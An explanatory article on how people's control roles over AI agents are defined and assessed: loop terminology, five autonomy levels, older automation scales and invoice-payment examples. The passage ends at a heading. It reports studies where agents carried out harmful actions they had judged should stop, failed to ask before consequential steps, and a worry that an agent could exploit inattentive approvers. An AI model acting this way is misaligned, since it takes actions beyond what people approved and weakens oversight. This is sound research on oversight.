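# Human control roles for AI agents: how they are defined and how they are assessed from code and documentation

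## What is a human control role, and why would anyone assess one?

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as editing files, sending email or paying a bill. A human control role is what a person can do, and is expected to do, to direct, correct, approve or stop an agent while it works. The role ranges from being in charge of every step to having almost nothing to do. Researchers have proposed several scales for describing it, and a few have tried to determine it from an agent's code or documentation without running the agent.

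Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that handles supplier invoices in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software. The agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the details, looks up the supplier in the company's records and drafts a purchase invoice. If it cannot identify the supplier, it stops, and a person called the agent supervisor can steer it by instructing it to create a new supplier record. The supervisor can then open the record and fill in whatever is missing. The new record stays blocked until someone in the company unblocks it, usually after calling the supplier's finance department.

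Later, the supervisor reviews the draft invoice and confirms it, which is approval. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* classes creating a supplier and converting a draft into an invoice as high-risk actions that need a person's consent. The software also keeps a timeline of every step the agent took, but an auditor who opens it a week later can only read it.

Microsoft's agent only prepares invoices, while Ramp's software can also pay them. Ramp customers can let it turn drafts into bills automatically, and each bill then goes through the customer's own approval workflow. For eligible invoices, the software can create a virtual card for the exact amount, enter the card details in the supplier's payment portal on the due date and match the transaction to the bill. These steps require no manual work, and a confirmation arrives when the payment is complete. A bookkeeper might approve the bill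 and then only be notified of the payment. If the company didn't require approval for small bills, the bookkeeper would only be notified of those bills and their payments.

### Agents and the people around them

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. A buyer can't learn from either definition what remains for a person to do.

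In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding, also called orchestration code, passes the model its inputs, runs the tools and determines when the agent has to wait for a person. A language model on its own only produces output, such as a request to pay invoice 418. The orchestration code either carries out that request immediately or holds it until someone approves. A point where the code holds a request is called an approval gate.

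*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request for its services. The user need not be human. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. This definition fits a chat window better than the invoice mailbox, where a supplier's email sets the Payables Agent to work. The supplier is hardly the agent's user, and the supervisor who can stop the agent may have requested nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem. When an agent seeks approval during its work, the line between user and overseer blurs, and one person has to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's steps.

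Two other parties, the developer and the deployer, also shape the role, though they may not be present when the agent runs. The developer builds the agent, and the deployer, often a different party, configures it and puts it to use. For example, Microsoft developed the Payables Agent, but the company that activates it chooses the mailbox and assigns the permissions. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction in its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act excludes purely personal use from its definition of "deployer", but a wider sense that includes a private person who sets up an agent at home is more useful for agents. An "operator" in the Act can be a provider, deployer, importer or distributor, whereas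 in research on agents it means a person who steers the agent.

### Autonomy, agency and capability

People often use "autonomy" for anything impressive about an agent, and this causes trouble for anyone trying to work out a person's role. Feng and colleagues, whose scale of five user roles runs from operator to observer, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Agency, in their usage, is the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out, and the agent's tools largely set its limits. (They do not insist that software has real intentions. Any impetus for an action will do.)

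Their examples show that autonomy and agency can vary independently. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has high autonomy because no one is involved, and low agency because it can only do arithmetic. Another agent might have many tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter and access to files, but stop before each step for its user's consent. It has much higher agency and lower autonomy. The first agent may need little supervision because it can do so little, while the second could do a good deal of damage if its user stopped paying attention.

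Capability, meaning how well the agent performs its tasks, is also a separate matter. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks. An agent with excellent scores may still have to consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone if its tasks are simple and well defined. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent's autonomy is, within limits, a design decision made by its developers. A benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to determine the person's role.

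Definitions of autonomy differ. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score autonomy on two groups of attributes, impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach, so their autonomy score includes much of what Feng and colleagues call agency. An agent that can execute arbitrary code scores high on actions even if a person approves every step. Two research teams may therefore rate the same agent's autonomy differently even when they agree on the person's role.

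### In, on and out of the loop

An older vocabulary describes the person by position. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises force; and machine learning, where people's responses supply training data. The best-known set of three terms comes from the weapons debate. In 2012, Human Rights Watch used "in the loop" for robots that deliver force only on a human command, "on the loop" for robots that a human operator can override, and "out of the loop" for robots that need no human input.

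An agent with a human in the loop cannot take a consequential action until a person approves it. An agent with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. An agent with the human out of the loop acts without human involvement.

A person in the loop can be told apart from a person on the loop by what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the payment waits while the bookkeeper is at lunch, the bookkeeper is a gate, even if the approval would have been routine. If the payment goes out unless the bookkeeper objects within ten minutes, the bookkeeper is a switch.

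The log reader is harder to classify. Baum and Laux count someone who reviews logs periodically as on the loop, with a delay, provided that the reviewer can still change how the system behaves in future. A scale by Simmler and Frischknecht, which Cihon and colleagues reproduce, has a separate step, "off the loop", for a system that acts and then informs a human, and reserves "out of the loop" for one that acts independently. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) uses both terms to mean the complete absence of humans from the process. So a bookkeeper who reads payment confirmations on Friday afternoons, after the payments have been made, could be on the loop or off it, depending on the author.

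Even with agreed labels, the phrases don't specify what the person decides, what they can see or when they are asked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, lists positions a person may hold, including setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction and investigating an incident. Each position gives the person different information. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong account number in a later step, while someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent requests consent only after doing something irreversible, the person is being notified and has no control over that action.

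A person's role in controlling an agent also varies from one action to the next. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of the loops that developers write to keep coding agents working without step-by-step prompting. Human approval appears in 36 percent of the loops, mostly where an action is destructive, touches a live system, involves money or reaches outside parties. Someone reading these loops therefore has to ask which actions wait for human approval, not just whether a human is involved.

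### Who wants the role assessed

Cihon and colleagues give three reasons for measuring an agent's autonomy, and all three require some account of the person's role. The first is risk. An agent that pays a wrong invoice loses money, which is worse than wasting someone's time by drafting one, and how often this happens depends partly on who could have stopped the payment. Companies' safety frameworks often set their thresholds by whether an AI system can complete a multi-step task autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. Feng and colleagues caution that an agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that needs no click.

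The second reason to assess a control role is to choose safeguards. A company that knows its agent will act for long stretches without a person can restrict the agent's access, release it in phases or build in a point where it hands over to staff. Feng and colleagues suggest that tests should also fit the role. For agents that mostly run alone, they suggest closer scrutiny of long-term planning, and for agents that work closely with their users, closer scrutiny of the components that determine when to seek feedback.

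Liability is another reason to assess a control role. Suppose the invoice was fraudulent and the bookkeeper approved it. Whether the bookkeeper, the employer or the software company should answer for the loss depends a good deal on whether that approval was a real decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, warns against putting a person into a process to deflect accountability. Its example, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), is Durham Constabulary, a British police force that used an algorithm to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the rating. When staff rely on a system that heavily, the EDPS says the deployer should treat it as though it operated autonomously.

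Regulators have begun asking organisations to document human control roles. An EDPS (2026) checklist on automated decisions calls on organisations to define oversight clearly, document it properly and fit it to the context and level of risk. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents, as summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), asks organisations to allocate responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users, and to have human oversight that can override, intercept or review an agent's actions. NIST has requested information on controls, including approvals for consequential actions, and on what documentation would help firms assess the security of the agents they build.

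Buyers and users also want to compare products. Microsoft and Ramp both offer AI for handling supplier bills, and a customer would want to know that only one of the two can send money. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" for this sort of purpose, in which an outside body would attest to the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Users would benefit from this information. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role when working with agents, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

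### Why inspect artifacts

The direct way to find out what a person does is to run the agent and watch. For an agent that pays invoices, this requires a test mailbox, a dummy accounting system, invented suppliers, a payment service that moves no real money, and somebody to play the bookkeeper. Mitchell and colleagues note that testing agents thoroughly over many steps costs far more than testing systems that give a single response, and that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage.

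Evaluators can assess human control roles from technical artifacts, which are things they can inspect without running the agent, such as source code, configuration, instruction files or documentation. Cihon and colleagues, who tried this approach on ten applications, see four advantages in reading code. The agent takes no actions, so it can't cause harm during the evaluation. Reading code costs less than running the agent. Developers can do it before release, when a missing approval gate is still easy to add. And evaluators can apply the same criteria to large numbers of agents, or to successive versions of one agent.

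These are good reasons to try, but they give little indication of how accurate the answer will be. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection misses the adjustments an agent makes in response to its user. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but think the interaction between user and agent determines the role. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for agents, points out that software enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as written instructions. A line of text telling the agent to get consent before paying is weaker evidence of a checkpoint than code that blocks the payment until the user consents.

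A person's control role also depends on how the deployer configures the agent and what the person does. According to Ramp's help page, a customer can allow or forbid automatic bill creation, but the page doesn't show which setting a given customer chose. Code may hold every payment until the bookkeeper clicks, but it doesn't show whether the bookkeeper opens the invoice first. How much of a person's control role can we learn from code and documentation alone, and how much can we see only when the agent is running with people around it?

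## What can a person do in each of the five roles?

Feng and colleagues explain their scale by giving one agent the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The agent's model, its tools and the computer it shares with the user stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At L1, the lowest autonomy level, the user is an operator who runs the whole project and calls on the agent for help. At L5, the user is an observer who can watch the agent or shut it down.

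The role names can be confusing at first because they describe the user. In an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent present alongside this one, "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI. OpenAI's Operator agent also shares its name with one of the roles, but Feng and colleagues class its user as a collaborator.

| User's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent contacts the user | What the user can do |
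|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (L1) | The user | The user, with the agent doing subtasks on command | To offer help or get a suggestion approved | Direct everything, call on the agent, accept or decline its suggestions |
| Collaborator (L2) | Both | Both, often in parallel | Often, about progress and problems | Edit the plan and the work, divide up tasks, take over at any point |
| Consultant (L3) | The agent, with the user's feedback | Mostly the agent | To ask for expertise or preferences, or when it is stuck | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
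| Approver (L4) | The agent | The agent | To get consent, credentials or help with a blocker | Set conditions for approval, approve or reject, supply what is missing |
| Observer (L5) | The agent | The agent | Never | Read the logs, use an emergency off switch |

The same exercise works for invoices. Suppose a company has an agent that can read a mailbox, look up suppliers and orders, write to the accounts and send payments. A bookkeeper asks it to deal with the week's invoices. One, from a timber merchant, offers a 2 percent discount for early payment and lists a bank account the company has never paid before. Taking the discount is a matter of preference, since some companies would rather hold on to their cash, but the new account might be a sign of fraud. The model, tools and accounting system stay the same at all five levels.

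### From operator to collaborator

At L1 the bookkeeper opens the merchant's email, decides to check the invoice against the order and asks the agent to find the order. The agent may point out that the bank account is new and offer to search old emails for an explanation, but it waits for the bookkeeper's approval before searching. The bookkeeper decides about the discount, then tells the agent to make the payment. The agent does not continue the work while the bookkeeper is at lunch.

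Feng and colleagues think L1 suits high-stakes work that takes expertise, where mistakes are costly or somebody has to answer for them, and people who are still learning a skill. They place Microsoft Copilot here, along with ChatGPT Canvas, an editor for writing and code, and IdeaSynth, a tool for developing research ideas. (All their placements rest on public releases and demos as of June 2025, and the products may have changed since.)

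They do not specify how much planning an L1 agent should do. Even "find the order" involves small decisions that a bookkeeper would not want to be asked about, such as which folder to search first. But if two orders match the invoice, the bookkeeper should choose between them, so the agent has to recognize when a decision belongs to the bookkeeper.

Unlike an L1 agent, an L2 agent has its own work to do while the user does something else. It drafts a plan for the week's invoices, and the bookkeeper edits the plan, keeps the timber invoice and leaves the routine ones to the agent. They then work in the same ledger at the same time. If the agent reports that it can't open a password-protected PDF, the bookkeeper decides whether to follow up. The bookkeeper can also type over a delivery charge that the agent recorded under the wrong heading, or take over and finish the job if the agent keeps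 reloading the same page.

Feng and colleagues write that L2 needs a way to pass control in both directions and a view of progress that the user and agent share. At this level they place the research systems Cocoa and Co-Gym, along with OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser on its user's behalf. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), described a demo in which Operator booked a restaurant table and bought concert tickets, but switched to a "takeover mode" so that the user could enter login details. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator also paused on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user went idle or left the page, so the user had to keep watching.

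The open questions at L2 are mostly about handovers. If the bookkeeper takes over halfway through a payment, corrects the amount and hands the task back, an agent that doesn't notice the correction might restore the old figure. Feng and colleagues also ask how the agent should decide what to delegate to the user, and how people can learn to delegate well to an agent whose strengths they don't yet know.

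### From collaborator to consultant

At L3 the user can no longer change the work directly and has to ask the agent to change it. The agent plans the week, then revises the plan when the bookkeeper tells it to leave the timber invoice until Thursday. While working, it asks whether the company would rather take the discount or keep the cash until the due date, and whether the bookkeeper knows why the merchant has changed banks. The bookkeeper can comment on an entry, pause the agent or have it redo a step.

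The test for telling a collaborator from a consultant is whether the user can edit the work and take it over, or can only request changes. Feng and colleagues say only that at L3 there "may be no mechanism" for taking direct control, so an L3 agent could still have one. The test can also be hard to apply in practice. Most bookkeepers have their own login to the accounting system and can correct an entry whoever made it. Feng and colleagues place GitHub Copilot Agent, a coding agent, at L3, but a programmer can presumably still open the files and edit them. Whether a user is a collaborator or a consultant may therefore depend on permissions in the surrounding software as much as on the agent.

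Their other L3 examples are Gemini Deep Research, which writes research reports, and Replit Agent, which builds apps. In all three products the agent does most of the planning and the work, so when it consults the user matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues list the right timing as an open question. They also ask how the agent can get useful feedback and what it should do when one requested change leads to many others.

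In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents choose when to ask a human for help. They took 300 coding and database tasks, removed or made unclear three to five necessary pieces of information in each, and gave the agents a tool for asking a human. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0 to 5.3 percent, and its questions uncovered only 14 percent of the gaps.

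In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 percent of the gaps when it saw only the task description and 61 percent when it could also explore the database. An agent that consults its user only about the initial plan would therefore miss most of what it needs to ask. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, can't ask about the merchant's new account until it has opened the invoice and compared it with the supplier's record. However, Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that had a single correct answer, so their results apply more to asking for facts than to asking for preferences, which a consultant also provides.

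### From consultant to approver

An L4 agent stops for its user only when it needs consent, credentials or help with something it cannot resolve. Before the agent starts, the bookkeeper might require it to ask before paying more than 1,000 dollars or paying a new account. The agent shows its plan but does not wait for comments. It decides by itself to take the discount, then asks for permission before paying the merchant's new account. It would also stop if a supplier's portal needed a password that it didn't have. The bookkeeper can approve or reject the payment, or supply the password.

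The boundary between L3 and L4 depends on whether the agent asks what the user wants or only whether it may go ahead. This is the hardest of the four boundaries to draw, as an example from Feng and colleagues shows. Before their L4 agent writes its report on the economy, it tells the user that it plans a casual document with bullet points and asks for confirmation. If the user rejects this, the agent offers a choice of other formats. The format is surely a preference, and the wrong layout does little harm, but Feng and colleagues class the agent as L4 because it has already picked a format. An L3 agent might instead ask the user to describe what the report should be like.

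The difference between an approver and a consultant matters because people tend to accept a choice that someone has already made for them. But the two roles can differ only in how the agent words its question. It might ask a bookkeeper to approve a choice ("Shall I take the discount?") or to state a preference ("Would you rather take the discount or keep the cash?"), and a bookkeeper who understands the discount could make the decision in response to either question.

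Later works that adopt the scale shorten the definition of L4 in different ways. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, the user interacts only when the agent encounters blockers. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, the agent turns to the user only for approval in specified risk scenarios. An agent that stops when it needs a password but never asks for permission fits only the first definition.

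An approval button doesn't identify an approver either, because other roles can have one too. Feng and colleagues also require "invocation or approval before actions" at L1, and agents at L2 and L3 ask for help with blockers. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before it completed a purchase or sent an email, yet its user counts as a collaborator. Two bookkeepers may use identical approval buttons in different roles. One who approves each step of their own plan is an operator, while one who approves two of forty payments in a plan that the agent made and carried out is an approver.

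Feng and colleagues place three agents at L4: SWE-agent and Devin, which write software, and Manus, a general-purpose agent. They think the level suits work with many low-stakes decisions, where constant questions would tire the user. They warn that such an agent may store passwords and other sensitive information, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. They also worry that users will lose interest and approve requests without reading them, and that an agent with its own aims could exploit this to get risky actions approved. They leave open how an agent can recognise a consequential action that the user didn't list in advance.

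### From approver to observer

At L5 the agent pays the timber merchant at the new account and takes the discount. If the payment fails, it tries another way or works around the problem. The bookkeeper can read all this in the activity log, but the only control is an emergency off switch. The switch stops everything the agent is doing, so the bookkeeper can't hold back the suspicious payment without also stopping the other thirty-nine.

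An assessor could ask whether the user can change what the agent does next without shutting it down. If so, the agent is at L4 or below. An off switch helps only if somebody sees the problem in time. Feng and colleagues leave open what monitoring tools an observer needs, how to design the switch, and what should happen after someone uses it. What happens after a shutdown matters for invoices, because an agent that stops between sending a payment and recording it leaves the accounts wrong.

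They don't recommend L5 for most purposes because small errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. They see a case for it where a person's interventions would make the result worse, for instance because the information is too complex for people to follow, or where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world. Paying suppliers meets neither condition. Their two examples of suitable uses are both research systems. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist runs experiments and writes papers about them.

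Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the scale for regulated work such as public administration and give the observer more power than Feng and colleagues do. Their observer "monitors and can intervene". In their example, compliance checks run from start to finish and a supervisor reviews the exceptions that the system flags. If the supervisor's decision on an exception affects what the agent does with it, that person would be an approver under Feng and colleagues' definitions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* keeps the strict version, in which the user has no means of involvement. A buyer who reads that a product operates at L5 therefore needs to know which definition of L5 is being used.

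### Is autonomy a design decision?

The invoice example so far supports Feng and colleagues' claim that developers can choose an agent's level deliberately. Only the orchestration code and the interface changed between L1 and L5; the model stayed the same. Those changes determined whether a plan waits for comments, whether the bookkeeper can edit the agent's entries, and which payments the software holds.

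*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that ExxonMobil deliberately allows to do less than they can. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can run the whole repair unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, partly because no one can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues add that the company could also restrict the first agent to advice without reassessing its capability.

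A developer can thus make a strong agent ask for approval, or let a weak one run unattended just by removing the approval gates. Zheng and colleagues, who disagree somewhat with Feng and colleagues about whether this is wise, treat capability as an upper limit on the autonomy that an organisation should allow. They criticise the five-role scale for offering no way to assess either capability or the consequences of a given level. Safin and Balta make the related point that when a person has fewer chances to correct errors, the agent has to be reliable by itself, so its developers must either restrict its tools or use a better model. A task that needs an approver with one model might be safe with an observer if the model is stronger.

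These arguments are about which level to choose, and the developer still makes that choice. Feng and colleagues could accept them, since they acknowledge that capability can influence autonomy.

A more serious difficulty is that at L3 and L4 the user's role depends on the agent stopping at the right moments, which the developer doesn't fully control. Safin and Balta distinguish two ways of bringing in a person. A checkpoint is a fixed pause at a set step, regardless of the agent's assessment of its own work. An escalation is a pause the agent initiates because it judges that it shouldn't continue alone. "Hold every payment above 1,000 dollars" can be a checkpoint, and the code that enforces it works equally well however capable the model is. "Ask before doing anything consequential" calls for an escalation, so it requires the agent to identify which actions are consequential.

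OpenAI's tests of Operator show why a list of fixed checkpoints is hard to complete. Before adding its safeguards, the company ran the model on 100 tasks that users might request. The model made 13 mistakes, 5 of them potentially severe or to some degree irreversible. One was an email to the wrong person, and sending email is an obvious action to put on the list. Another was a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and few people would think to require approval for a reminder.

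*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested both kinds of instruction. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, three models chose correctly 97.3 to 100 percent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case. When ten models had to judge for themselves, making an action irreversible reduced how often they went ahead by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 65 points in one model and not at all in another. The three annotators who labelled the scenarios also disagreed at times about whether the agent should simply act, with an agreement score of 0.543, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the models' inconsistency may therefore reflect real uncertainty about what counts as consequential.

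An agent may recognise that an action is risky and still not stop. In Pochampally's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5 percent of cases when it judged a described action, but asked the user a question in only 4.2 percent when it carried out the same tasks with tools. All ten models asked less when acting. The two set-ups differed in several respects, and Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference caused the drop. *SEAM* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that operate websites, which carried out between 18 and 51 percent of the harmful actions in the test. The researchers had also shown the same models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, and the models had answered "stop" for 81 to 89 percent of the harms they later committed.

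Training narrows the gap between what the developer wants and what the agent does. OpenAI wanted Operator to ask before actions that affect the outside world. On a test of 607 tasks, it did so in 92 percent of the cases that called for it, missing about one in twelve. For the later GPT-5.5, *GPT 5.5*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports rates of 94 percent in general and almost 100 percent for financial transactions. The higher rate is reassuring when the invoice agent sends money. The lower rate may apply when it changes the bank details in a supplier's record, which moves no money but can enable fraud.

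Scores for completing tasks are a poor guide to this ability to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete the first task and hold back on the second, which differs in a single detail. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Among pairs where the detail raised the stakes, scores ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 percent. A model that completed the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second. The ability to stop also responds to training. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking well-aimed questions, both its questions and its results improved, including in a domain where it had not trained.

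Newer models than the ones in these studies may ask more reliably, but Feng and colleagues' claim needs a qualification however good models become. Developers can decide what the code enforces, but where the agent must judge when to involve its user, they can only choose the behaviour they want and then train and test for it. This makes L5 the easiest level to impose, because an agent that never asks needs no judgement about asking. L1 is also fairly easy, since the agent mostly waits for instructions. Consultants and approvers depend most on the agent's judgement, and people in these roles are supposed to catch its mistakes without watching every step.

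### When the user is another AI

Since an agent's user can be another AI, the scale also covers systems in which agents give each other work. Feng and colleagues point out that a system of only L1 agents would make no progress, because every agent would be waiting for instructions. Knowing the agents' levels would help developers work out which ones they can usefully combine.

This means that an agent's level does not always show what a person can do. Suppose the company adds a finance agent that answers the invoice agent's requests for consent. The invoice agent still stops at the timber merchant's new account, asks for permission and waits. Its user, now the finance agent, is an approver, so it is still an L4 agent, but no person has looked at the payment. Such arrangements already exist in software development. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists "agent-approving agents" among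 the features of current practice there.

Safin and Balta would count the change differently. They say the autonomy of the whole system goes up when a sub-agent takes over a task that a person used to handle. They measure how much the system involves people, while Feng and colleagues measure how much one agent involves whoever or whatever uses it. Both measures are reasonable, but only the first is about human control. It is also closer to what regulators care about. Safin and Balta note that the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk applications, and payment approval by a finance agent is not human oversight.

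The five roles can still describe human control if an assessor follows each request for consent until it reaches a person. If the finance agent forwards every request about a new account to the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper is an approver for those payments. If the agent answers every request itself and the bookkeeper can only read its log and switch it off, the bookkeeper is an observer, even though the records show an approval for every payment.

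## How do other taxonomies divide the roles?

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user can do. Most other scales grade the machine by what it does or how much of the job it does alone. The best-known early scale comes from research on underwater robots, and the scales people now apply to AI retain much of its structure.

### From underwater robots to cars

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. They proposed ten levels of automation to counter the tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not, according to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*.

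In the wording that most later authors quote, the computer offers no help at level 1. It lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and always informs the person afterwards. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

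Several things vary along this scale. Up to level 4, the computer takes over more and more of the choosing. Levels 5 and 6 correspond to Baum and Laux's gate and switch. From level 7 up, the computer always acts by itself, and only the person's knowledge of its actions changes. An observer who can read a complete log is at level 7 or 8, while at level 9 the bookkeeper might never hear about a payment.

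In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper reprints the ten levels, but the table's title, as reproduced in MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, limits them to "decision and action selection".

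Rating each stage separately shows differences that a single rating would hide. Microsoft's Payables Agent and Ramp's software both collect invoices and extract their details with little help, so they score high on the first two stages. They differ most at the last stage, because Ramp's software can send the money. A bookkeeper who approves every bill might have the same say over the decision in both products, but Ramp's software can then send the payment without another check.

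The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) standard J3016 defines six levels of driving automation on a single scale, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 one system assists the driver, and level 2 combines several, but the driver has to stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no intervention under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

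The lower driving levels depend on how much of the driving the car does. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person has to be ready to take over. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive itself, so someone in a level 4 car on a suitable road has no more to do than someone in a level 5 car. Level 3 is awkward for the driver, who has nothing to do until the car suddenly needs help. Sheridan criticized the definition of this level in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018), forty years after his own scale.

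### Scales for AI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence and name each level after the AI's role. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for small subtasks, and at level 2 it is a consultant that plays a substantial part, but only when a person calls on it. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while the person gives guidance or does subtasks, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues also hold that greater capability makes the higher levels possible but does not determine which level to use, so they partly agree with Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a choice.

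Simmler and Frischknecht's *A Taxonomy of Human–Machine Collaboration* (2021) stays closer to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Its upper steps differ in whether the person has to approve an action, can veto it, hears about it afterwards or has no part in it. Three of these steps correspond to levels 5, 6 and 7.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to agents in general, on a scale from A.0 to A.5. At A.0 the system can do only what is dictated by its principal, the person or group (or sometimes another AI) that directs it. At A.1 it does one automated task, and at A.2 it does several while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it otherwise. At A.5 it does everything without oversight.

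Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately from "efficacy", an agent's power to affect its environment. An AI adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them, even if both work unaided. Grading the two separately avoids a problem in Cihon and colleagues' scoring system, which combines the agent's powers and the person's oversight into one score. But the efficacy scale divides environments into only three types: simulated environments, those where the agent affects the outside world only through people, and physical ones where it handles tangible objects. An agent that transfers money from a bank account without human help doesn't fit neatly into any of these.

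Some scales include the difficulty of the work. Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework that NIST developed in the 2000s, rates a robot on its independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. A robot that crosses rubble unaided therefore rates higher than one that crosses an empty car park unaided. Similarly, an invoice agent that resolves disputed bills in four currencies would rate higher than one that handles tidy PDFs from regular suppliers. The complexity ratings are useful when choosing an agent, but only the independence rating describes the bookkeeper's role.

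*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) goes further in this direction by basing its levels on how proficient the AI is at forming hypotheses, running experiments and reasoning. The levels sound like roles, with the AI as a "collaborator" at level 2, but an AI could qualify as a collaborator and still need a scientist's permission for every experiment.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) assigns an agent a higher level as users give less input and developers write less of the code that determines what it does. The two don't always change together. A developer could let the model choose every step in processing an invoice but still make it wait for the user to click each time, which would give up much of the developer's control but not the user's.

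All these scales rank systems from less to more autonomous. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) describes the roles people have around a machine learning system, without ranking them. Creators design and build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions based on those outputs, and examiners audit it. Two other roles cover the people the decisions affect and the people whose data the system uses. The paper defines these roles to work out who needs which explanation of the system's behaviour.

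In invoice processing, the software company is the creator, the clerk who uploads a PDF is an operator, the bookkeeper who decides whether to pay is an executor, and the auditor is an examiner. In a small firm, one person might be both operator and executor. A level scale usually describes only one person or group working with the machine, so it can't show that the clerk started the work and the bookkeeper is responsible for it. The functions don't show how much power each person has, since an executor may study each invoice or approve forty at once.

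### The same words for different roles

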